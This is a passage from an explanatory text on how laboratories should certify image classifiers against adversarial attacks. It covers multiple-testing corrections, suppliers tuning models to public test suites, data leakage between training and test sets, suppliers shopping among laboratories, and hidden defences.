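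Repeated tests also give a supplier more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a supplier submits five versions, each exactly at the mark for road signs in general, and the laboratory tests each on new random images with a 5% chance of a wrong pass. The chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies:

- In fixed sequence testing, every version gets the full 5%, but no later version can pass after one has failed.
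- In the fallback procedure, the laboratory divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance. If a version passes, the next one can use its share as well.

Fixed sequence testing suits a product that keeps passing, but it stops at the first failure, so a repaired sign classifier could never pass. Under the fallback procedure, with a 2.5% significance level for each of two versions, the repaired classifier would need 631 survivors out of 1,000 instead of 626. Neither method corrects for weak attacks, so the new version also needs its own expert attack.

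### Preventing suppliers from gaming the test

A supplier can tune a model to a public suite until it passes, without making it much more robust. A reasonable compromise is for the laboratory to use a few new attacks in each round and publish them after the verdict. Keeping them secret permanently would prevent suppliers from testing their own products against them and a second laboratory from repeating the result. If a model does far worse against the new attacks than its score on the public suite suggests, the supplier has probably tuned it to that suite, perhaps unintentionally.

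The test images need similar protection. Schweighofer and colleagues say that developers should have no way of inspecting them. Hidden images can still be too similar to the training data. The researchers describe a pneumonia detector whose developers randomly divided 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients into training and validation sets. The same patients appeared in both, and the reported performance fell when the developers corrected this. Photographs of one road sign from several angles could cause the same problem, so the laboratory should make sure that no sign in its test images also appears in the training data.

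Suppliers can also shop around for a lenient verdict. If an expert at any one laboratory has a 70% chance of finding a fault, a faulty product passes there 30% of the time. A supplier who goes to three laboratories without disclosing it has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass, assuming the experts work independently. To prevent this, suppliers should have to register each test before it begins, and the verdict should count every valid adversarial example that any of the laboratories found.

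If a supplier hides the defence even from a laboratory that has signed a confidentiality agreement, the certificate must not mention attackers with full knowledge. If the laboratory gets the design, it should test the model with and without the defence. If the defence stops the standard attacks but makes no difference to an attack designed for it, the supplier should not advertise the defence as a source of robustness.

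Even a supplier that gives full access can waste the expert's time by delivering code that barely runs. The time limit should start only once the expert can run the complete system and compute gradients wherever they exist. If it had started earlier, the nine days might have gone into installing old software, and the 56 adversarial examples would not have been found.
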